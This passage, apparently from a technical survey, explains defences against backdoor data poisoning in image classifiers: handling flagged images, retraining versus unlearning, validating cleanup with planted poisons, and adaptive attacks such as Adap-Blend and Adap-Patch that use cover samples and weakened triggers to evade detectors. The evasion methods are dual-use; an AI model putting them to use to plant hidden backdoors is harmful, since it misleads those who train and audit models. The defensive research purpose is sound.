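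The safest order is to screen the classes first, then set the cut-off within each suspicious class using clean references. If a class is actually poisoned, the defender can use a lower cut-off there, because any clean images removed by mistake will come only from that class.

### What to do with the flagged images

Removing the flagged images from the training set is the simplest option and usually the best when the false positive rate is low. The defender should store them separately instead of erasing them, since they may be needed to trace the attacker or to restore a small class that lost too many images.

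Having people check suspect images before discarding them can undo the cleaning. Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed 10.8% of poisons that had both an altered image and a wrong label, and rejected 9.13% of clean images. If people with those error rates checked SCR's 996 suspects from the patch attack, they would return about 459 clean images to the dataset, but also 53 poisons, raising the number of poisons left from nine to 62. The annotators missed more than 86% of correctly labelled poisons, so in an attack that used those, they would return most of the poisons they checked.

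Human checking is better used to learn what the detector has found. A person can look at a hundred suspect images, notice a repeated yellow square and then search the whole dataset for it. An image should not go back into the dataset just because it looks normal.

A defender can also correct the labels and keep the images. Sabolić's team had already trained a network without labels and fitted a separate model of each class's feature vectors. After finding the poisoned class, they divide its images into likely poisons, likely clean images and an uncertain group that they leave out of training. Each likely poison x, with label y, gets the new label

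y′ = the class c ≠ y for which p_c(f(x)) is largest

where f(x) is the feature vector and p_c measures how typical that vector is of class c. A truck with a patch, labelled "frog", should become a truck again. They train a classifier on the clean images, then continue training it on the relabelled ones.

The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 for different combinations of data. The attacker poisoned 10% of the dataset in the first three attacks and 1% in Adap-Patch, an attack designed to make poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones in feature space.

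| Training data | BadNets patch | Blended image | WaNet | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole poisoned dataset | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 81.0% |
| Whole poisoned dataset, then relabelled images | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Images judged clean | 95.9% | 51.0% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Images judged clean, mixed with relabelled images | 3.7% | 10.5% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Images judged clean, then relabelled images | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

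Removal alone left the patch backdoor almost intact. The dataset had 5,000 poisons, so a detector that missed only 1% of them would leave 50, and the "clean" part evidently contained enough to keep the backdoor working. Relabelled images counteract the missed poisons by acting as cover samples, as they probably did for the earlier SimCLR-based filter.

In the patch test, relabelling lowered the model's accuracy from 93.8% after removal alone to 91.7% after the extra training. Relabelling also needs a list of suspects with few clean images. If a defender applied the formula to SCR's 996 suspects, the 505 clean images among them would all receive wrong labels, because the formula excludes the label an image already has. Clean-label poisons also receive wrong labels, since their original labels were correct. The method still reduced the success rate of the label-consistent attack from 99.3%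 to 0.06%, but anyone who later reused the relabelled images would be training on false labels.

Sabolić and colleagues warn that the defence fails if it misses the target class, as it did for an attack that works at a very low poisoning rate. The choice between discarding and relabelling flagged images depends mostly on the precision of the list. Relabelling suits a list that is nearly all dirty-label poisons, while discarding is safer for a mixed list or one with clean-label poisons.

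### Retraining or unlearning

After cleaning the dataset, the defender can train a new model from random weights or try to remove the poisons' effect from the existing one. The second approach, called unlearning, is attractive when training takes a lot of compute.

Hou and colleagues tested both with the images that FLARE had flagged. In each epoch, their unlearning procedure first adjusts the weights to minimise

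−L(flagged images)

where L is the average loss, so the model gets worse at giving the poisons their false labels. It then minimises

L(remaining images)

to restore the accuracy that the previous step damaged. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy where there are two numbers. The last column is the rate at which the trigger misled a model trained only on clean data.

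| Attack | No defence | Retrained | Unlearned | Never poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 0.6% / 94.0% | 0.4% / 93.0% | 0.6% |
| WaNet | 97.8% | 0.7% / 94.1% | 2.3% / 91.6% | 0.7% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 0% / 84.6% | 5.3% / 83.8% | 1.1% |
| SIBA, a sparse, faint trigger | 98.7% | 23.9% / 94.2% | 2.7% / 92.2% | 25.1% |
| Patch, all-to-all | 83.4% | 0.8% / 93.5% | 0.2% / 93.1% | 0.5% |

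Unlearning stopped these backdoors about as well as retraining but left the model less accurate. Accuracy averaged 91.1% over the eight attacks with a single target class, compared with 92.6% for retraining. Unlearning did better against SIBA because it trains the model to resist the trigger. Retraining only lowers the attack's success rate to that of a model never trained on poisoned images, and SIBA's trigger misleads even that model.

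The evidence for unlearning is narrower than it appears from the table. In these tests, FLARE's lists contained nearly all the poisoned images and almost no clean ones. If half the images on a list were clean, the model would also unlearn many good examples. Any poisoned images missing from the list would stay in the data used for relearning. The method's developers also ran the tests themselves, on backdoors they had chosen, and included no triggerless attacks. The results do not establish that the backdoor stays removed if someone trains the model further.

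Sabolić's results give some support to repairing an existing model. In a model trained on all the poisoned images, further training on relabelled images cut the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 1.5%. But the attack designed to hide in feature space still worked 8.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% when the researchers had first trained the model on the cleaned data.

Retraining from random weights is therefore the better choice if the defender has the time and compute. The new model never trains on the removed images, so the only remaining risk comes from poisons that the detector missed. Unlearning is a reasonable temporary measure for a deployed model while its replacement trains.

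The label-consistent row is a reason to be careful about judging either approach by its attack success rate. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, which for a clean-label attack on one class would mean poisoning all 5,000 of that class's images. Removing all the poisons would then remove the whole class. The accuracy of 84.6% is what one would expect from a model that classifies nine classes normally and never recognises the tenth. Such a model has an attack success rate of zero because it never predicts the class the attacker wants.

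### SCR's retraining test

Yang and colleagues checked their cleaning more carefully. Besides the random-removal control described earlier, they trained one model on the dataset with the known poisons removed, which is what a perfect detector would leave, and another on the original, unpoisoned dataset. The results are averages over the attacks.

| Dataset | Images removed | Accuracy | Target-class accuracy | ASR |
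|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 94.58% | 92.55% | 93.56% |
| | Flagged by SCR | 94.61% | 92.95% | 0.54% |
| | All known poisons | 94.87% | 95.26% | 1.11% |
| | None, unpoisoned data | 94.97% | 92.80% | Not applicable |
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 74.34% | 74.78% | 66.52% |
| | Flagged by SCR | 74.75% | 86.33% | 0.08% |
| | All known poisons | 74.62% | 89.89% | 0.20% |
| | None, unpoisoned data | 74.54% | 87.00% | Not applicable |
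| Tiny ImageNet | Random | 62.87% | 67.56% | 59.59% |
| | Flagged by SCR | 63.11% | 85.78% | 0.12% |
| | All known poisons | 62.98% | 88.22% | 1.12% |
| | None, unpoisoned data | 62.96% | 82.00% | Not applicable |

The control is strict because it removes many poisons too. The patch attack on CIFAR-100 used 2,500 poisons. If the attacker drew them evenly from all the classes, the target class contained those poisons and 475 clean images. SCR flagged 2,485 poisons and about 247 clean images, or 92% of the class if all those clean images were in it. Removing that share at random would leave about 200 poisons and fewer than 40 clean images. This helps to explain why the control lowered the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to 66.5% and damaged the target class so badly.

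SCR's false alarms mainly affect the target class, where accuracy was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than with a perfect detector. Overall accuracy differed by less than 0.3 points. Compared with models trained on unpoisoned data, SCR's models were more accurate in the target class on two of the three datasets. This doesn't mean that poisoning and cleaning improved the class, because when an attacker takes images from other classes, removing them leaves those classes smaller, and the model may then predict the target class slightly more often.

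SCR's attack success rates are also slightly lower than those of a perfect detector. SCR can't have removed more poisons than a perfect detector, so the difference probably comes from chance or from the clean target-class images it discarded. A model trained on fewer of those images is less likely to predict the target class for any image. Once the attack success rate is near that of an unpoisoned model, a further drop doesn't show that the cleaning was better.

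### Checking the result without knowing the poisons

These researchers knew which images they had poisoned, but a defender normally doesn't. A model that performs well on clean test images may still have a backdoor. The following procedure gives the defender some evidence by creating a test with a known answer.

1. **Plant known poisons in a copy of the dataset.** Add a published attack, with its own trigger and target class, and keep a list of the altered images. Train a suspect model on the copy and confirm that the trigger works. Then run the detector with the settings intended for the real scan, and count how many planted images it finds.

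The number of planted poisons should match the smallest attack that worries the defender, since a detector that catches an attack with 500 patched images may miss one with 50. If it finds 95 of 100 planted poisons, its true detection rate for that attack is probably between about 89% and 98%. The planted attack should target a class that the first scan did not flag, so that two attacks don't mix within a class.

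The test is worth repeating with at least a patch, a pattern over the whole picture and a clean-label attack, because some detectors in the comparison at the start of this section found every poison of one kind and none of another. A detector that finds planted patches but misses planted waves provides little evidence that the real dataset is free of waves.

2. **Retrain on the cleaned copy and test the planted trigger.** The detection rate alone isn't enough, as the UltraClean results showed. The defender should set the cut-off at the point where the planted attack stops working, with some margin.

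The trigger's success rate on the retrained model needs to be compared with its rate on a model that never trained on the planted images. SIBA's trigger misled such a model on 25.1% of test images, so a rate of 24% after cleaning would mean the cleaning had worked. The same rate would mean it had failed against an ordinary patch, whose baseline is below 1%.

3. **Remove a random set of equal size.** For the real dataset, train one model on the cleaned data and another after removing the same number of images from each class at random. Repeat both with several random seeds. If the cleaned model is clearly less accurate, the detector has probably removed unusual but valuable clean images, such as a frog photographed from below.

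The control recommended for confirming suspects after an incident, retraining with randomly chosen images removed, also works in the planted copy. If the planted attack also fails in models retrained this way, the test provides little evidence about the detector.

4. **Compare accuracy class by class.** In the CIFAR-100 control, accuracy in the target class was 12.2 points lower than on unpoisoned data, but overall accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. An operator who looked only at the overall figure would have missed the damage.

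Small test sets make these comparisons noisy. For a class with accuracy around 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point with 1,000 test images and about three with 100. With only 100 images, a two-point fall means little unless it recurs across several training runs. If a class has lost too much accuracy, the defender can collect new images for it from a trusted source, which is safer than restoring flagged ones.

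5. **Scan the cleaned dataset again.** Removing one attack can expose another. SCR, for example, compares each class with the median class, and methods based on a covariance depend on which images remain. The defender should train a new suspect model for this scan, because the old one has already learned from the removed images. A second detector with a different assumption is more informative than the same one twice.

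The second scan needs a stopping rule that suits the cut-off. A method that always removes a fixed share of images will delete some even from clean data. Spectral signatures removed 15% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, and three passes at that rate would leave 61% of the dataset. The defender should stop when the detector flags no more images than it flags in trusted data. If the scan still singles out a class, it is better to examine that class before deleting anything else.

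## Attacks built to evade cleaning, and the limits of detection

A scan that flags nothing beyond its usual false alarms is evidence only against attacks that the detector would have caught. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone has poisoned a dataset. The detector would expose 95% of such attacks and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of poisoning falls to

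(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

If the attacker has adapted to the detector so that it catches only 10% of such attacks, a clean scan lowers a 5% chance of poisoning only to 4.5%. Planting known poisons in a copy of the dataset measures the detection rate for published attacks, but not for an attack that someone designed after reading the detector's paper.

### How an attacker can weaken the signal

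Every detector depends on some difference between poisons and clean images, and an attacker who knows that difference can try to shrink it. Using fewer poisons leaves less for a statistical test to find. Cover samples make the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class. Varying the poisons stops them from forming one tight group. Each of these changes also makes the backdoor harder for the model to learn, so the attack loses some of its effectiveness.

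Outlier filters judge an example by its distance from the others, so poisons that lie close together can make one another look normal. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022) that poisons coordinated in this way can pass several common filters. Their attacks aimed to raise the overall error of simple text classifiers, an increase that ordinary testing can reveal. The result is a reason for caution about outlier filters in general, but it doesn't measure how well image backdoors evade the detectors described here.

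### Adap-Blend and the loss of separate clusters

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE all assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean images with the same label form separate groups in the suspect model's feature space. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can prevent this separation.

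Two things may explain why a network normally represents poisoned and clean images differently. First, the trigger has to override everything else in the picture, so the network learns an extremely strong response to it. Second, the network learns the backdoor as a shortcut unrelated to its normal task, so training doesn't push it to represent the two kinds of image alike.

The Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks counter both tendencies with cover samples, which force the network to use the rest of the picture as well as the trigger. The training images also carry weaker, more varied versions of the trigger, and the attacker uses the full version only on the finished model. The trigger is a translucent overlay in Adap-Blend and a set of patches in Adap-Patch.

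The main tests used 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, or 0.3% of the dataset. The table gives the share of poisons that each detector found.

| Detector | Plain overlay | Adap-Blend | Plain patch | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100% | 0% |

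The patch results are clearer evidence that adapting an attack helps it evade detection than the results for Adap-Blend, the better-known attack. Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the plain overlay, so their failure against Adap-Blend cannot be attributed to the adaptation. All four detectors found nearly every plain patch but at most a tenth of the adapted ones. After cleaning and retraining, Adap-Patch still worked at least 93% of the time. However, a person might notice its patches more easily than an overlay.

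Concealment cost Adap-Blend some of its power. Its attack success rate (ASR) with no defence was 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the plain overlay. With the number of poisons fixed at 150, adding covers hid the poisons from SPECTRE but kept weakening the attack:

| Cover samples | ASR with no defence | Poisons SPECTRE found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% |
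| 200 | 74.1% | 0% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% |

Keeping the covers but using the same full trigger in training and in the attack lowered the attack success rate to 52.1%, and SPECTRE found 28.0% of the poisons. Using fewer poisons without the adaptation did not prevent detection, since SPECTRE still found 84% of them when a plain overlay attack used only 50.

The attack can also hide only a limited number of poisons. When Qi and colleagues tried between 50 and 1,000, concealment became much worse at the top of that range, because so many examples of the trigger taught the network to respond strongly to it despite the covers.

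Even at 150 poisons, the poisoned and clean images had not merged completely. When the researchers used the true list of poisons to find the best straight boundary between the two groups, the distributions on either side still differed. The detectors failed partly because they had to find that boundary without the list.

### Newer detectors against Adap-Blend

Some of the same researchers later developed confusion training, a detector that interferes with training so that detection doesn't depend on separate clusters. Yang and colleagues included it among the nine detectors they ran against Adap-Blend. Each table cell gives the share of poisoned images found, then the share of clean images flagged.

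| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | No class identified | No class identified | No class identified |
| SPECTRE | 83.4% / 0.2% | 17.2% / 0.8% | 56.0% / 0.1% |
| Beatrix | 40.8% / 3.7% | 13.6% / 3.8% | 7.0% / 5.3% |
| Confusion training | 0% / 5.6% | 98.6% / 0.4% | 85.0% / 3.9% |
| FLARE | 1.0% / 9.9% | 0.2% / 1.0% | 0% / 0.5% |
| PSBD (2025) | 90.4% / 21.5% | 9.6% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 3.6% |
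| AGPD (2025) | 97.0% / 0.2% | 94.2% / 1.1% | 97.7% / 33.4% |
| SAM-Beatrix (2026) | 64.0% / 5.0% | 78.6% / 5.1% | 29.3% / 5.0% |
| SCR (2026) | 98.6% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 0.6% | 98.7% / 0.3% |

Only AGPD and SCR found most of the poisons on all three datasets, but both also flagged many clean images. AGPD discarded a third of the clean images on Tiny ImageNet. SCR flagged about 1,770 clean images on CIFAR-10, which would be more than a third of the target class if they all came from that class. PSBD and SAM-Beatrix, though recent, both failed on at least two datasets by the paper's 80% standard.

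These tests used a version of the attack that was easier to detect. The CIFAR-10 dataset contained 500 poisons, more than three times as many as in the original experiment, and poisons become harder to hide as their number grows. This probably helps to explain why SPECTRE found 83.4% of the poisons here and 6.9% in the original, though it was also given the target class and the number of poisons. Yang and colleagues kept only attacks with an ASR above 80%, which would have excluded the original Adap-Blend, at 76.5%. Their rule therefore tends to exclude attacks that trade some success for concealment.

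### Attacks aimed at SCR and SAGE

Adap-Blend was built to evade the clustering and spectral methods of its time, so a detector that works differently may catch it even if other attacks might still evade that detector. In a strong adaptive test, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and tries several strategies, and the evaluators report how well each attack still works. Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method this way.

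The evidence for SCR is more limited. Yang and colleagues designed an attack against it, but they report it in an appendix, separately from the comparison that produced SCR's high averages. A detector's own developers may also overlook a weakness that an outsider would exploit. The twelve attacks in the main comparison were not designed to exploit SCR's reliance on a shared shift or on a single unusual class, which an attacker could try to do.

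Han and colleagues did not test SAGE, which compares each image with a few verified poisons and verified clean images, against an adaptive attack. They argue that an attacker would find it difficult to make poisons less similar to the verified poisons or more similar to the verified clean images, because the attacker doesn't have the network that measures similarity and can't know which images the defender will later verify.

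The second obstacle is more convincing than the first. Han and colleagues trained their network on a public dataset with a published procedure, so an attacker could train a similar one and hope that the poisons transfer. Neither obstacle stops an attacker from exploiting the weakness mentioned earlier by making the poisons more varied, so SAGE's results apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

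### Hiding from detectors and surviving repair

An attack that evades a detector may still fail if the defender repairs the model. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that using more poisons makes an attack more likely to survive repair but also easier to detect. A defender can exploit this trade-off by repairing a model even when no detector has found anything wrong, since an attack with few poisons is easier to remove.

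They measure a repair by the expected value of

clean accuracy − attack success rate

so that a defence can't score well by ruining the model. A backdoored model with 94% accuracy and an ASR of 100% scores −6 points. If a repair leaves 92% accuracy and an ASR of 2%, the score rises to 90. Resetting all the weights would remove the backdoor too, but on a ten-class task accuracy and ASR would both be about 10%, for a score near zero.

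Experiments with the repair method described earlier varied the number of poisons in six attacks, including Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, which were built to evade detectors. The method does not try to detect poisons, and it worked on every CIFAR-10 model poisoned in these experiments.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also improved the search for a trigger by comparing the suspect model with a repaired copy. Many patterns can fool any image classifier, so it is hard for a method such as Neural Cleanse to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness. Both models share the ordinary weaknesses, so a pattern that affects the suspect model much more strongly than the copy is likely to be the trigger. They also found that backdoors in large models, including CLIP, were easier to detect but harder to remove.

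Results on Adap-Blend also support part of Lukas and Kerschbaum's trade-off, since the attack became easier to find as the number of poisons approached 1,000. But more poisons don't always help a detector that inspects the dataset. Activation clustering, for example, can fail once the poisons are no longer a minority in their class. The trade-off is therefore a reason to combine scanning with repair, but it doesn't guarantee that heavily poisoned datasets are easy to clean.

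### Natural features that work as backdoors

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detection method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a feature that occurs naturally in the data without making assumptions about the attack or the images.

In their first example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A model trained on the result was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when someone added a hat to it. Cats sometimes wear hats, and every label was right, so it isn't obvious what a detector should flag.

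An attacker may not need to change the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that adding antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". These learned associations work like backdoors, as the repeated birthday cake in CC3M did, but they come from ordinary photographs.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something, and that each assumption tells an attacker what to break:

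| Assumption | Example of a defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisons separate from clean images in feature space | Activation clustering, SPECTRE | Adap-Blend keeps them together |
| The trigger is small or has some other known form | Neural Cleanse | A hat is a large, ordinary object |
| Training on poisons doesn't improve accuracy on clean images | Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) | Clean-label poisons can still teach the normal task |
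| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Training many models on separate parts of the data | Many useful features occur in only a few images |

### The strongest feature

They themselves assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training image with that feature helps the model on other images that have it.

Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature, after training on random subsets that contain exactly k other such images. The margin is the model's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength is

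s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose the margin on images with a yellow square averages 3.00 when the training subset contains 200 of them and 3.02 when it contains 201. The strength at 200 is 0.02. One more picture with grass in it might raise the margin on other grassy pictures by only 0.001.

The argument for the assumption is that g must rise steeply at some point if the attack works. With no poisons, the model rarely gives the attacker's label to triggered images, so g(0) is low, but g is high once all the poisons are present. Also, if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

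Khaddaj and colleagues turn this into a detection algorithm:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the dataset.
2. For each image i, use the results to estimate a weight wᵢⱼ for every training image j, so that adding up the weights of the images in a subset predicts the margin on image i. The researchers call this a datamodel.
3. Look for a group of images that help one another more than outsiders help them. For a group G, the quantity to maximise is

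   Σ over i in G of (average wᵢⱼ for j in G − average wᵢⱼ for j outside G)

4. Since the number of poisons is unknown, try ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, start from 1,000 random groups and keep swapping images in and out while the total improves.
5. Score each image by how often it ends up in a final group, giving less weight to large groups. Remove the images with the highest scores and retrain.

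Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough, the best group of the right size is exactly the set of poisons. Finding that group exactly is impractical, so the search in step 4 only approximates it.

### Results in eight CIFAR-10 settings

The table gives the attack success rate after the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in the second setting, and retrained the model. The first two dirty-label rows use one trigger, and the next two use another. The last two clean-label attacks omit the noise that usually strengthens such attacks.

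| Attack | Poison ratio | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
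| Clean-label, no noise | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, no noise | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The strongest-feature method kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 4% in every setting. ISPL, which rests on a different assumption, did slightly better in the first six settings and lost less accuracy, and the strongest-feature method was clearly better only in the last two. The strongest-feature method lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, partly because its fixed cut-off discards so many images. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at least 85% of the images it removes are clean.

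The second setting also revealed a gap in the argument for the assumption. An effective attack has to make g rise steeply somewhere, but the algorithm measures the slope only at the number of poisons in a typical subset. With 5% of the dataset poisoned and each subset containing half of the dataset, a typical subset already had enough poisons to teach the backdoor, so adding another changed almost nothing. The estimated backdoor strength separated poisons from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.609, where guessing gives 0.5. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the dataset raised this to 0.993. Computing the AUROC requires the true list of poisons, which a defender doesn't have, so a defender couldn't use it to tell that the subsets were too large.

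Training the networks on a dataset of very small images took about a day on 16 Nvidia V100 processors. The eight settings did not include Adap-Blend, whose cover samples would probably reduce the trigger's measured strength.

### What trusted images and a known incident restore

Khaddaj and colleagues prove results about the algorithm, but they support the claim of indistinguishability only with examples. The examples are enough to show that no detector can work on every dataset without making assumptions. A defender with information from outside the dataset may still be able to detect poisoning. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit, for instance, is suspicious because people know what stop signs mean. The argument is most troubling for clean-label attacks such as the hats, where a person would see nothing wrong with the label.

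A clean reference set provides another kind of outside information, which is how often a feature normally occurs. Suppose 5% of the cats in a dataset wear hats. If that were the natural rate, the chance of finding no hats among 100 trusted cat pictures from a comparable source would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

so their absence would be strong evidence that someone had altered the dataset or collected it differently. If only 0.5% of the cats wear hats, the same chance is about 61%, and the trusted pictures reveal very little. The comparison also requires the defender, or the detector, to pick out hats as a feature worth counting. SCR avoids naming the feature by looking for any shared shift that the references can't explain, but that is an assumption too.

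Once a defender knows of a specific wrong output, they no longer have to decide which of the dataset's many features is malicious. They can test whether a group of suspect images caused the error by retraining the model without them. This test works whether the cause is a natural feature or a planted one.

Confirmed poisons narrow the search further. Han and colleagues point out that a defender with only clean examples has to treat every difference from them as suspect, while a confirmed poison shows which difference matters. This could help even against Adap-Blend, since the researchers still found a difference between its poisons and clean images when they knew which were which. But they used all the poisons to find it, and Han and colleagues did not test whether two or three would be enough.
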